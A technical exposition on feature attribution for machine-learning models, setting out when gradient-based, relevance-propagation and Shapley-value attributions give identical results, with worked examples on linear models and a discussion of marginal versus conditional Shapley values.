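# When gradient, relevance and Shapley attributions provably coincide

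## What the methods compute and what it means for them to coincide

A feature attribution method takes a trained model and one of its inputs and returns a number for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. If a bank's model scores loan applications, the features are things like income and existing debt, and the attribution shows how far each of them moved one applicant's score. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For some classes of model, though, the formulas become equal, and methods with quite different motivations return exactly the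 same numbers.

The model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as the score of a single class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. The paper's reason is that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so the baseline supplies a stand-in value, such as a black pixel, a vector of zeros in place of a word, or the feature's average over the data.

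Many methods aim at completeness, which requires the attributions $a_i$ to add up to the whole difference between input and baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Game theorists call this condition efficiency and economists call it budget balance. It fixes the total and leaves the division open.

### Methods that use the gradient

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves and everything else stays put. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

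$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if $x_i$ went to zero. The method therefore implicitly uses a zero baseline, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. To use another baseline $x'_i$, one can replace the factor $x_i$ with $x_i - x'_i$, which gives gradient times (input minus baseline).

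Multiplying each input's change by the slope at the final values can overstate or understate the total change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers a firm that buys a foreign good and spends $a \cdot p \cdot c$, the amount times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5. An example where the method gives too little uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the most common nonlinearity in the networks discussed here. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so gradient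 times input is also zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x = 0$.

Integrated Gradients (IG) repairs both cases by averaging the slope along the straight line from baseline to input. Write $u(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line. IG multiplies the average slope by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha\right] \cdot (x_i - x'_i).$$

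On the purchasing example, IG assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. These sum to 86, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$, as IG attributions do in general. To see why, let $g(\alpha) = f(u(\alpha))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG attributions on the right. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

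The argument needs the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. ReLU networks normally satisfy this because the line crosses their kinks at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an exception, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The whole path lies on the kink, so IG does not exist there.

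### Methods that pass relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT use the internal structure of the network as well as its output. A typical unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of the activations $a_i$ of the layer below and adds a bias $b_j$, which gives $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} a_i + b_j$. It then applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$ to get its own activation, $a_j = \sigma(z_j)$.

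LRP starts at the output unit with relevance $R = f(x)$ and works down towards the input. The variant LRP-epsilon uses the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

so each unit's relevance flows to its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero, and LRP-0 is the limit without it. LRP papers speak of conservation where others speak of completeness: relevance should neither appear nor vanish between layers. With the bias inside $z_j$, as here, conservation holds for LRP-0 only if one also counts the fraction $b_j/z_j$ that goes to the bias and never reaches an input feature.

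DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule runs the network on $x$ and on $x'$ and records every unit's values both times. It then computes a multiplier for each step. Across a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight $w_{ji}$. Across a nonlinearity, it is the change in output divided by the change in input, $(\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j))/(z_j - z'_j)$, or the ordinary derivative if $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are nearly equal. DeepLIFT multiplies these along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the products, as the chain rule does with derivatives. The attribution to feature $i$ is this sum times $x_i - x'_i$.

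Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that this recipe covers the other backward methods too. Only the factor at each nonlinearity changes:

- gradient times input uses $\sigma'(z_j)$;
- LRP-0 uses $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$;
- DeepLIFT (Rescale) uses $\dfrac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j}$.

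In this form it is easy to see where agreement might come from, and on ReLU networks LRP-0 and gradient times input do coincide.

### Occlusion and the Shapley value

The simplest way to measure a feature's contribution is to take it out and run the model again. Occlusion of one feature does this:

$$f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x'_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n).$$

Occlusion keeps every other feature at its actual value, so if two features each suffice for the prediction, occluding either one changes nothing and both receive zero attribution.

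The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, looks at all the other combinations as well. Let $N$ be the set of all features and let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

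The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. So the formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, if the features are added one at a time in random order. In any one ordering, the changes from all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages do too.

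A model does not come with a function $v$, so the user has to choose one. Write $x_S$ for the values of the features in $S$, $\bar S$ for the features outside it and $X$ for a random input from the data. The three usual value functions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{single baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],
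\end{aligned}$$

and they lead to baseline Shapley, marginal Shapley and conditional Shapley. Papers often justify the Shapley value by Shapley's theorem that it is the only division with certain fair properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem applies only after someone has fixed $v$. Different choices give very different results, so "the Shapley value" of a feature is not yet a definite number.

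### Where the equivalence results came from

IG and baseline Shapley both come from economics, where they were used to split a joint cost among people who demand different amounts of a service. IG is the Aumann-Shapley method of 1974, and baseline Shapley is the Shapley-Shubik method of 1971. Sun and Sundararajan extended both to attribution in general, allowing any starting point and negative shares, and worked out when the two agree. Separately, in work on neural networks, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP reduces to gradient times input on piecewise linear networks, provided the biases are in the denominators. Ancona and colleagues, who later compared the gradient-based methods in one notation, credit the same relation to Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*.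 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount that later work found counterexamples to the original claim that IG is the only method satisfying its axioms, though these did not affect its formula or completeness, and they prove uniqueness again from different axioms.

### A product and a single unit

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so there are 6 units to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

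The partial derivatives at the input are $x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 = 2$. Gradient times input is therefore $(2 \cdot 3,\ 3 \cdot 2) = (6, 6)$, twice too much in total. For IG, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and the attributions are

$$2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3.$$

Baseline Shapley averages over two orderings. If we add $x_1$ first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, and adding $x_2$ then raises it to 6. In the other ordering the roles are reversed, so the average attribution is $(3, 3)$.

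A second example, a version of which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use, has one feature and the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 12$ the output is 2 and the slope is 1, so gradient times input is 12. LRP-0 multiplies the output relevance of 2 by $12/2$, which also gives the feature 12, and assigns $-10$ to the bias. DeepLIFT compares the ReLU's input, $z = 2$, with its baseline value, $z' = -10$. The resulting multiplier is $2/12$, and the feature's attribution is 2.

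| Method | $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at $12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(6, 6)$ | $12$ |
| LRP-0 | no rule for products | $12$ |
| Occlusion | $(6, 6)$ | $2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(3, 3)$ | $2$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | no rule for products | $2$ |
| Baseline Shapley | $(3, 3)$ | $2$ |
| Change to divide | $6$ | $2$ |

Occlusion matches gradient times input on the product and IG on the single unit, so which methods agree depends on the function. The table has two gaps because the standard backward rules cover weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities but not one input multiplied by another, so an implementer has to add a rule for products. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had one, which splits the joint part of a product equally and would also give $(3, 3)$ on this example.

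### Why the plain gradient is a different quantity

The table deliberately omits the unmultiplied gradient, which people also use as an explanation, often under the name saliency map. It measures something different from the methods listed there, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\, x_1 + 10\, x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the final capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 came from the first investment and only \$10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore contributed more, although its gradient is smaller.

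Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, since it describes infinitesimal changes around the input, and call the methods in the table global attributions, since they describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. These terms are a little confusing because elsewhere, including in Sarpong and Commey's survey, a "local" explanation is one that concerns a single prediction, and every method here is local in that sense. It is safer to distinguish the gradient from the attributions by their units. The gradient is in dollars of final capital per dollar invested, so recording $x_2$ in thousands changes it a thousandfold, while the attribution is in dollars of final capital and stays the same.

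Ancona and colleagues also write that the two tasks converge when the model is linear. This is true in a weak sense, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so multiplying one answer by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the other. The two answers are equal only if every feature with a nonzero weight is exactly one unit above its baseline.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) sort methods into sensitivities (the plain gradient), attributions with an implicit baseline (gradient times input and LRP) and attributions with an explicit baseline (IG and Shapley methods). They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection, and used the system's known equations to derive a separate correct answer for each family. They conclude that the families measure different things and do not approximate one true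 explanation.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared a linear model's weights with its attributions. They fitted a linear classifier of film-review sentiment to 32,768 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On this classifier, Shapley values, IG and gradient times (input minus baseline) were identical, as algebra requires, but the raw weights differed from them. They then changed 116 of the features one at a time inside the language model and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The shared attribution had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of that effect, compared with 0.096 for the weights. With the signed effect, the correlations were −0.054 for the attribution and 0.410 for the weights.

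The signed comparison is weaker evidence against the attributions than it seems. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each attribution over many sentences. For a linear model, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluated sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets are drawn at random from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance.

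### What "coincide" can mean

The weakest claim is that two methods agree at one input. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input and IG are both 0 at $x = 8$, but at $x = 12$ gradient times input is 12 and IG is 2. Comparing heatmaps for a handful of images can establish only this kind of agreement.

Agreement at all inputs for one fixed baseline is a much stronger property, but it can fail when the baseline changes. For $f = x_1^2 x_2^2$ with the baseline at zero, IG and baseline Shapley both give each feature half of the output at every input. If the baseline is instead $(1, 0)$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, the output is 4 and the baseline output is still 0, but IG gives $(7/6, 17/6)$, roughly $(1.17, 2.83)$, while baseline Shapley gives $(1.5, 2.5)$.

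For the product $x_1 x_2$, IG and baseline Shapley agree at all inputs and all baselines. Sarpong and Commey use this function to show how much the baseline matters. At the input $(1, 1)$, IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from a baseline of $(1, 0)$, and baseline Shapley gives the same attributions in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree at all inputs and baselines exactly when the function is a sum of an additive and a multilinear part. The function $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is not of that form, but the methods can still agree on it from a particular baseline, because the theorem concerns agreement across all baselines.

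Gradient times input has no baseline to vary, so a claim about all baselines only makes sense for gradient times (input minus baseline). The choice of baseline matters in practice. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the mean as their baseline because about 87% of the feature values in their experiment are zero, and a zero baseline would have forced the attributions for those values to zero.

In the theory chapters that follow, two methods "coincide" when both give each feature the same attribution. Having equal sums is a much weaker condition. For a given baseline, the attributions from IG, baseline Shapley and, on networks without products, DeepLIFT always have the same sum because these methods are complete, even when they divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, IG assigns the whole change of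 1 to $x_1$, whereas baseline Shapley assigns half to each feature.

Equal rankings are another weaker form of agreement. On $x_1 x_2$, gradient times input is double IG, so both methods rank the features the same way, but gradient times input gives the wrong total. This matters to a user who wants to account for the score, though it may not to one who only wants a list of the most important features. Reported agreement between methods is very often only partial agreement of rankings. When Xie and Al-Moubayed replaced their linear classifier with a small ReLU network, the rank correlations among IG, gradient times (input minus baseline) and a Shapley approximation fell from 1 to between 0.42 and 0.80. They computed those correlations on absolute values, so two methods whose attributions differed only in sign would still correlate perfectly.

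## Linear models and the role of feature independence

A linear model computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If every method uses the same baseline $x'$, then all the methods introduced so far that work with a single baseline give feature $i$ the attribution

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The proofs take a line or two each, but Shapley values that replace absent features with values drawn from data, instead of a single baseline, are harder to handle. Marginal Shapley values still fit the formula, but conditional Shapley values fit it only if knowing some features doesn't change the expected values of the others, which is rare in real data.

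### The proof, method by method

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is $w_i$ at every point, so gradient times (input minus baseline) is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same product because it averages this constant derivative along a line and multiplies the result by $x_i - x'_i$. SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up noisy image heatmaps, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Every copy has gradient $w$, so the average is also $w$, and multiplying its $i$-th component by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the same product. Without that multiplication, SmoothGrad returns the weights.

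DeepLIFT differs from the gradient only in its factor at each nonlinearity. A linear model has no nonlinearities, even if it has several layers, so the DeepLIFT multiplier for feature $i$ is the overall weight $w_i$.

LRP-0 starts with relevance $R = z = w \cdot x + b$ at the output and passes down

$$R_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{z}\, z = w_i x_i,$$

which is the formula with $x' = 0$. In a stack of linear layers the factor $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$ is 1 at every unit, so LRP-0 also reduces to the input times the overall weight, as long as no $z_j$ is exactly zero. To give LRP another baseline, one can rewrite the model in terms of $u = x - x'$ and move the constant $w \cdot x'$ into the bias. LRP on the rewritten model gives $w_i u_i$. The stabiliser in LRP-epsilon spoils the equality slightly. With one unit it multiplies every attribution by $|z|/(|z| + \varepsilon)$, which is 0.995 for an output of 2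 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With several layers the shrinkage differs from unit to unit, so the proportions can change as well.

Occlusion subtracts the model's outputs for two inputs that differ only in feature $i$. In a linear model, all other terms cancel, leaving $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Baseline Shapley takes a weighted average of such differences over all sets $S$ of features that might already be present. For a linear model, the difference is the same for every $S$, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so the average is also $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

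Ancona and colleagues proved the zero-baseline case for gradient times input, IG, LRP-epsilon (with a negligible stabiliser), DeepLIFT and occlusion. They also noted that on a linear model, the attributions of any subset of features add up to the change in output from setting that whole subset to the baseline. Completeness requires this only for the full set of features. A later section considers whether a model must be linear for all the methods to agree.

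An experiment on a linear model therefore cannot show that one of these methods is better than another if they all use the same baseline. Any difference in the results must come from different baselines, sampling error or a bug.

Whether the methods agree also depends on which output they explain. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds but not in the probability. Take one feature with weight 1, no bias, and the input $x = 4$. For the log odds, every method with a zero baseline gives 4. The probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.982 at the input. IG gives the full change of 0.482, but gradient times input gives only 0.071, because the curve is nearly flat at $x = 4$.

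### What an unshared baseline does

Gradient times input and LRP have a baseline of zero built in, whereas Shapley software usually compares an input with a sample of data. Someone who applies these methods to the same linear model will get different numbers because the baselines differ, and may mistake this for a disagreement between the methods.

Take again the investor with $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ and stakes of \$100,000 and \$1,000, for whom a zero baseline gives $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$. (Ancona and colleagues print 1,000 for the second number, but this must be a slip, because their total of \$115,000 requires 10,000.) Now suppose that the average investor puts \$80,000 into the first investment and \$2,000 into the second. With this mean as the baseline, every method gives

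$$\big(1.05 \cdot 20{,}000,\ \ 10 \cdot (-1{,}000)\big) = (21{,}000,\ -10{,}000).$$

The second investment's contribution has changed from plus \$10,000 to minus \$10,000. Both values are correct. The first is a share of the investor's final capital of \$115,000. The second is a share of the \$11,000 by which this investor beats the average one, who ends with \$104,000. It is negative because this investor put less than average into the better investment, which reduced that lead.

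For a linear model, moving the baseline from $x'$ to $x''$ changes the attribution of feature $i$ by $w_i(x'_i - x''_i)$, which is the same for every input. If each feature has zero mean, the zero baseline and the mean baseline are the same point, so they give the same attributions.

This also means that a zero baseline depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives 20. Rewritten for Fahrenheit, the same model has weight $5/9$ and input 68, so gradient times input gives 37.8, although every prediction is unchanged. Image models have the same problem. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from $-1$ for background to 1 for a pen stroke, so their zero baseline is a mid-grey image. With that baseline, a linear model on those pixels would assign $-w_i$ to each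 background pixel, whereas with an all-background image as the baseline it would assign 0.

### Averaging over data: marginal Shapley and Linear SHAP

Marginal Shapley fills in the absent features with values from the data, without regard to the features that are present. For a linear model,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\, \mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

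When feature $i$ joins $S$, the term $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ turns into $w_i x_i$ and nothing else moves. So $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is the same for every $S$, and

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

This is the formula for a single baseline at the mean. The derivation uses the linearity of $f$ and of expectation. Linearity of expectation holds even for dependent variables, so the result does not require independent features.

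Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the formula Linear SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) framework. They credit the observation to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They list independence as an assumption because they define SHAP values by conditional expectations, which independence reduces to marginal ones. They also give the starting value $\phi_0$, the output with no features present, as $b$. This is correct only if $\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j] = 0$, for example when all the features are centred. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the general value, $b + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. For the investors above, that is \$104,000 rather than zero.

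When attributions are measured from the average prediction, two features with equal weights and equal values get different attributions if their means differ. Sundararajan and Najmi gave the example of $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(2, 2)$, where each feature is either 1 or 2 but the probability of a 2 differs between them. They regard the unequal attributions as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the difference is desirable if the aim is to explain a departure from the average, because a value far from its mean contributes more to that departure than a value close to its mean.

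If a method draws absent features from any fixed distribution with mean $m$, the result is $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, so only the mean of that distribution matters. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that many published methods differ only in three choices: which model behaviour to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results of the removals. Their survey includes methods that draw absent features uniformly from their range, jointly from the data, or one by one from their separate distributions. On a linear model, the last two give the same result, and the first replaces the mean with the midpoint of the range. The way of combining results doesn't matter either, because the change in output is the same for every $S$. Occlusion, the Shapley value and any other weighted average therefore return the same number,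 provided the weights add up to 1.

If a linear model has several outputs, the formula applies to each separately. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any rule satisfying Shapley's axioms must handle each output separately, even if the model is nonlinear.

### Conditional Shapley and correlated features

Conditional Shapley fills in the absent features with values that are typical given the present ones. On a linear model this means replacing each absent feature by its conditional mean, as Aas and colleagues show:

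$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\, \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes its own term from $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid X_S = x_S]$ to $w_i x_i$. It now also changes the estimates of the missing features, because $x_i$ carries information about them. Feature $i$ gets the credit for both changes.

In the simplest example, the model uses only one of its two features. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, let both features be standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.8, and take the input $(1, 2)$. The conditional mean of each feature is then 0.8 times the value of the other, so the expected value of $x_1$ given only $x_2 = 2$ is 1.6.

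| Features present | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $x_2$ | $0$ | $1.6$ |
| both | $1$ | $1$ |

In the marginal column, $x_2$ never changes anything and the attributions are $(1, 0)$. In the conditional column,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 1.6)\big] = 0.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.6 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.8.$$

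Four fifths of the output is attributed to a feature that does not appear in the model. The result is stranger at the input $(1, 3)$, where $x_1$ gets $-0.2$ and $x_2$ gets $1.2$, although the output is just $x_1$. Knowing that $x_2 = 3$ raises the expected output to 2.4, and then learning that $x_1 = 1$ lowers it to 1.

With general weights and correlation $\rho$, the same calculation for two standard Gaussian features gives

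$$\phi_1 = w_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2 x_1 - w_1 x_2),$$

and $\phi_2$ is $w_2 x_2$ minus the same correction. So correlation moves credit from one feature to the other and leaves the total alone. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated a case of this kind with the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features both variants gave $(1, 2, 3)$. When they correlated features, the credit spread among the correlated ones. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ correlate, the formula above puts their attributions at $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so the two approach an equal split of 2.5 each as $\rho$ approaches 1.

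With conditional removal, different ways of combining the results also disagree. In the example with $f = x_1$, conditional occlusion, which compares the full input with the input missing one feature, gives $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Adding each feature alone to an empty input gives 1 and 1.6. The Shapley value averages the two results for each feature, which gives $(0.2, 0.8)$. With marginal removal, all three procedures give $(1, 0)$.

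### How much independence the conditional variant needs

If the features are mutually independent, knowing $x_S$ does not change the distribution of the rest. The marginal and conditional value functions are then identical, for nonlinear models as well as linear ones. Sarpong and Commey write that the two agree only under mutual independence. This is right as a claim about all models. With two features and a model $f = h(x_1)$, conditional Shapley gives the unused feature

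$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[h(X_1) \mid X_2 = x_2] - \mathbb{E}[h(X_1)]\big),$$

and the only way for this to vanish for every function $h$ and every $x_2$ is for $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent.

For linear models, conditional and marginal Shapley values agree under a weaker condition than independence, since only means enter the formula. It is enough that $\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_S] = \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ for every feature $j$ and every set $S$ that does not contain it. For example, let $X_1$ be standard Gaussian and let $X_2$ be $X_1$ multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$ according to a fair coin toss. The features are strongly dependent because they always have the same absolute value, but knowing one does not change the expected value of the other. Conditional and marginal Shapley values therefore agree on every linear model of these two features.

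Zero correlation, however, is not enough to make marginal and conditional Shapley values coincide. If $X_1$ is standard Gaussian and $X_2 = X_1^2$, the correlation is zero, but $X_1$ determines $X_2$ completely. For $f = x_2$ at the input $(2, 4)$, marginal Shapley gives $(0, 3)$ and conditional Shapley gives $(1.5, 1.5)$. Checking a correlation matrix rules out this problem only if the features are jointly Gaussian, because zero correlation then implies independence.

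Lundberg and Lee list feature independence and model linearity as two separate simplifications. When features are independent, the conditional average equals the marginal average, and when the model is linear, the average output equals the output at the average input. Without linearity, baseline Shapley from the mean can differ from marginal and conditional Shapley even if the features are independent. For example, for one standard Gaussian feature with $f = x^2$ and input 2, baseline Shapley from the mean gives 4, but marginal and conditional Shapley both give 3.

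### Which variant is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations, on the grounds that most models cannot handle missing inputs and the expected output given the known features is a natural substitute. Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so their Kernel SHAP algorithm samples the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones. They treat the resulting marginal expectation as an approximation of the conditional one.

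Aas and colleagues set out to improve the approximation. They argue for the conditional expectation because it is the best guess of the prediction, measured by squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. They warn that ignoring dependence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. In one simulation, they fitted a linear regression to three Gaussian features and raised the correlation from 0 to 0.98. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent but worse than their new estimators when the correlation was strong.

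Janzing and colleagues replied that this work was improving the wrong thing. They argue that explaining an algorithm requires asking how its output changes when we set some of its inputs, which in causal inference is called an intervention. This differs from observing a value. If we observe that $x_2$ is high, we can infer that $x_1$ is probably high too, but typing a high value into the program's $x_2$ field doesn't change $x_1$. The expected output after an intervention on the features in $S$ is exactly the marginal $v(S)$, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world, because the argument concerns only the numbers fed into the program. It follows that the marginal $v(S)$, which Kernel SHAP treats as an approximation, is the right quantity to compute.

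They support this with a binary version of the earlier example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For $f = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, conditional Shapley gives each feature $1/4$, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. This is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing, because the axiom applies to $v$, not $f$. Feature 2 does change the conditional $v$, since $v(\{2\}) = 1$ while $v(\emptyset) = 1/2$.

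The same example also supports conditional Shapley values. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ give identical outputs on every input that can occur, so no data could distinguish them. Conditional Shapley uses only these outputs, so it gives both models $(1/4, 1/4)$. Marginal Shapley gives $(1/2, 0)$ for $x_1$ and $(0, 1/2)$ for $x_2$, and the difference comes entirely from inputs like $(1, 0)$ that never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, objects on practical grounds that marginal values rely on the model's output at implausible combinations of features absent from its training data, where that output has little relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly objects that baseline and marginal removal put too much weight on the algebra of the model compared with the statistics of the data.

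Implausible inputs are less of a concern than usual for a linear model, because the model is the same weighted sum everywhere, including at unusual feature combinations. Marginal Shapley values also depend on the background distribution only through the feature means. If an attribution is supposed to measure how much a feature contributed to the model's output, it is hard to see how a feature outside the formula could deserve credit. Conditional Shapley values instead measure how informative a feature's value is about the output, which can also be worth knowing.

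Experiments have not settled whether marginal or conditional Shapley values are the right choice, because each side measured error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues scored methods by their distance from the true conditional Shapley values, which marginal methods estimate only when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, including 1,000 small regressions on smartphone motion data, and took $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ as the correct answer. For a linear model, marginal Shapley values are algebraically equal to this expression, so their only possible errors were sampling errors.

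### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, because marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They give one example application for each.

The first example is a bank's model for loan defaults, a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loan records. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value and set to their means in that order, to see how fast the predicted log odds of default fell. They fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was guaranteed, because setting feature $i$ to its mean in a linear model lowers the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking can do better at any step. The example is still a fair illustration of why a rejected applicant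 would want marginal values, since conditional values may lead them to change something that the bank's formula does not contain.

The second example is a search for genes that influence a drug's effect. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of the expression levels of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that pushes most weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also give credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped.

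This is evidence that conditional values can help in discovery, but Chen and colleagues got a similar result faster by fitting an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, and explaining it with marginal values. This also recovered more true genes than the Lasso with marginal values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Marginal values on a linear model need only the mean of each feature, while conditional values need the joint distribution and, for an exact answer, a sum over all subsets of features.

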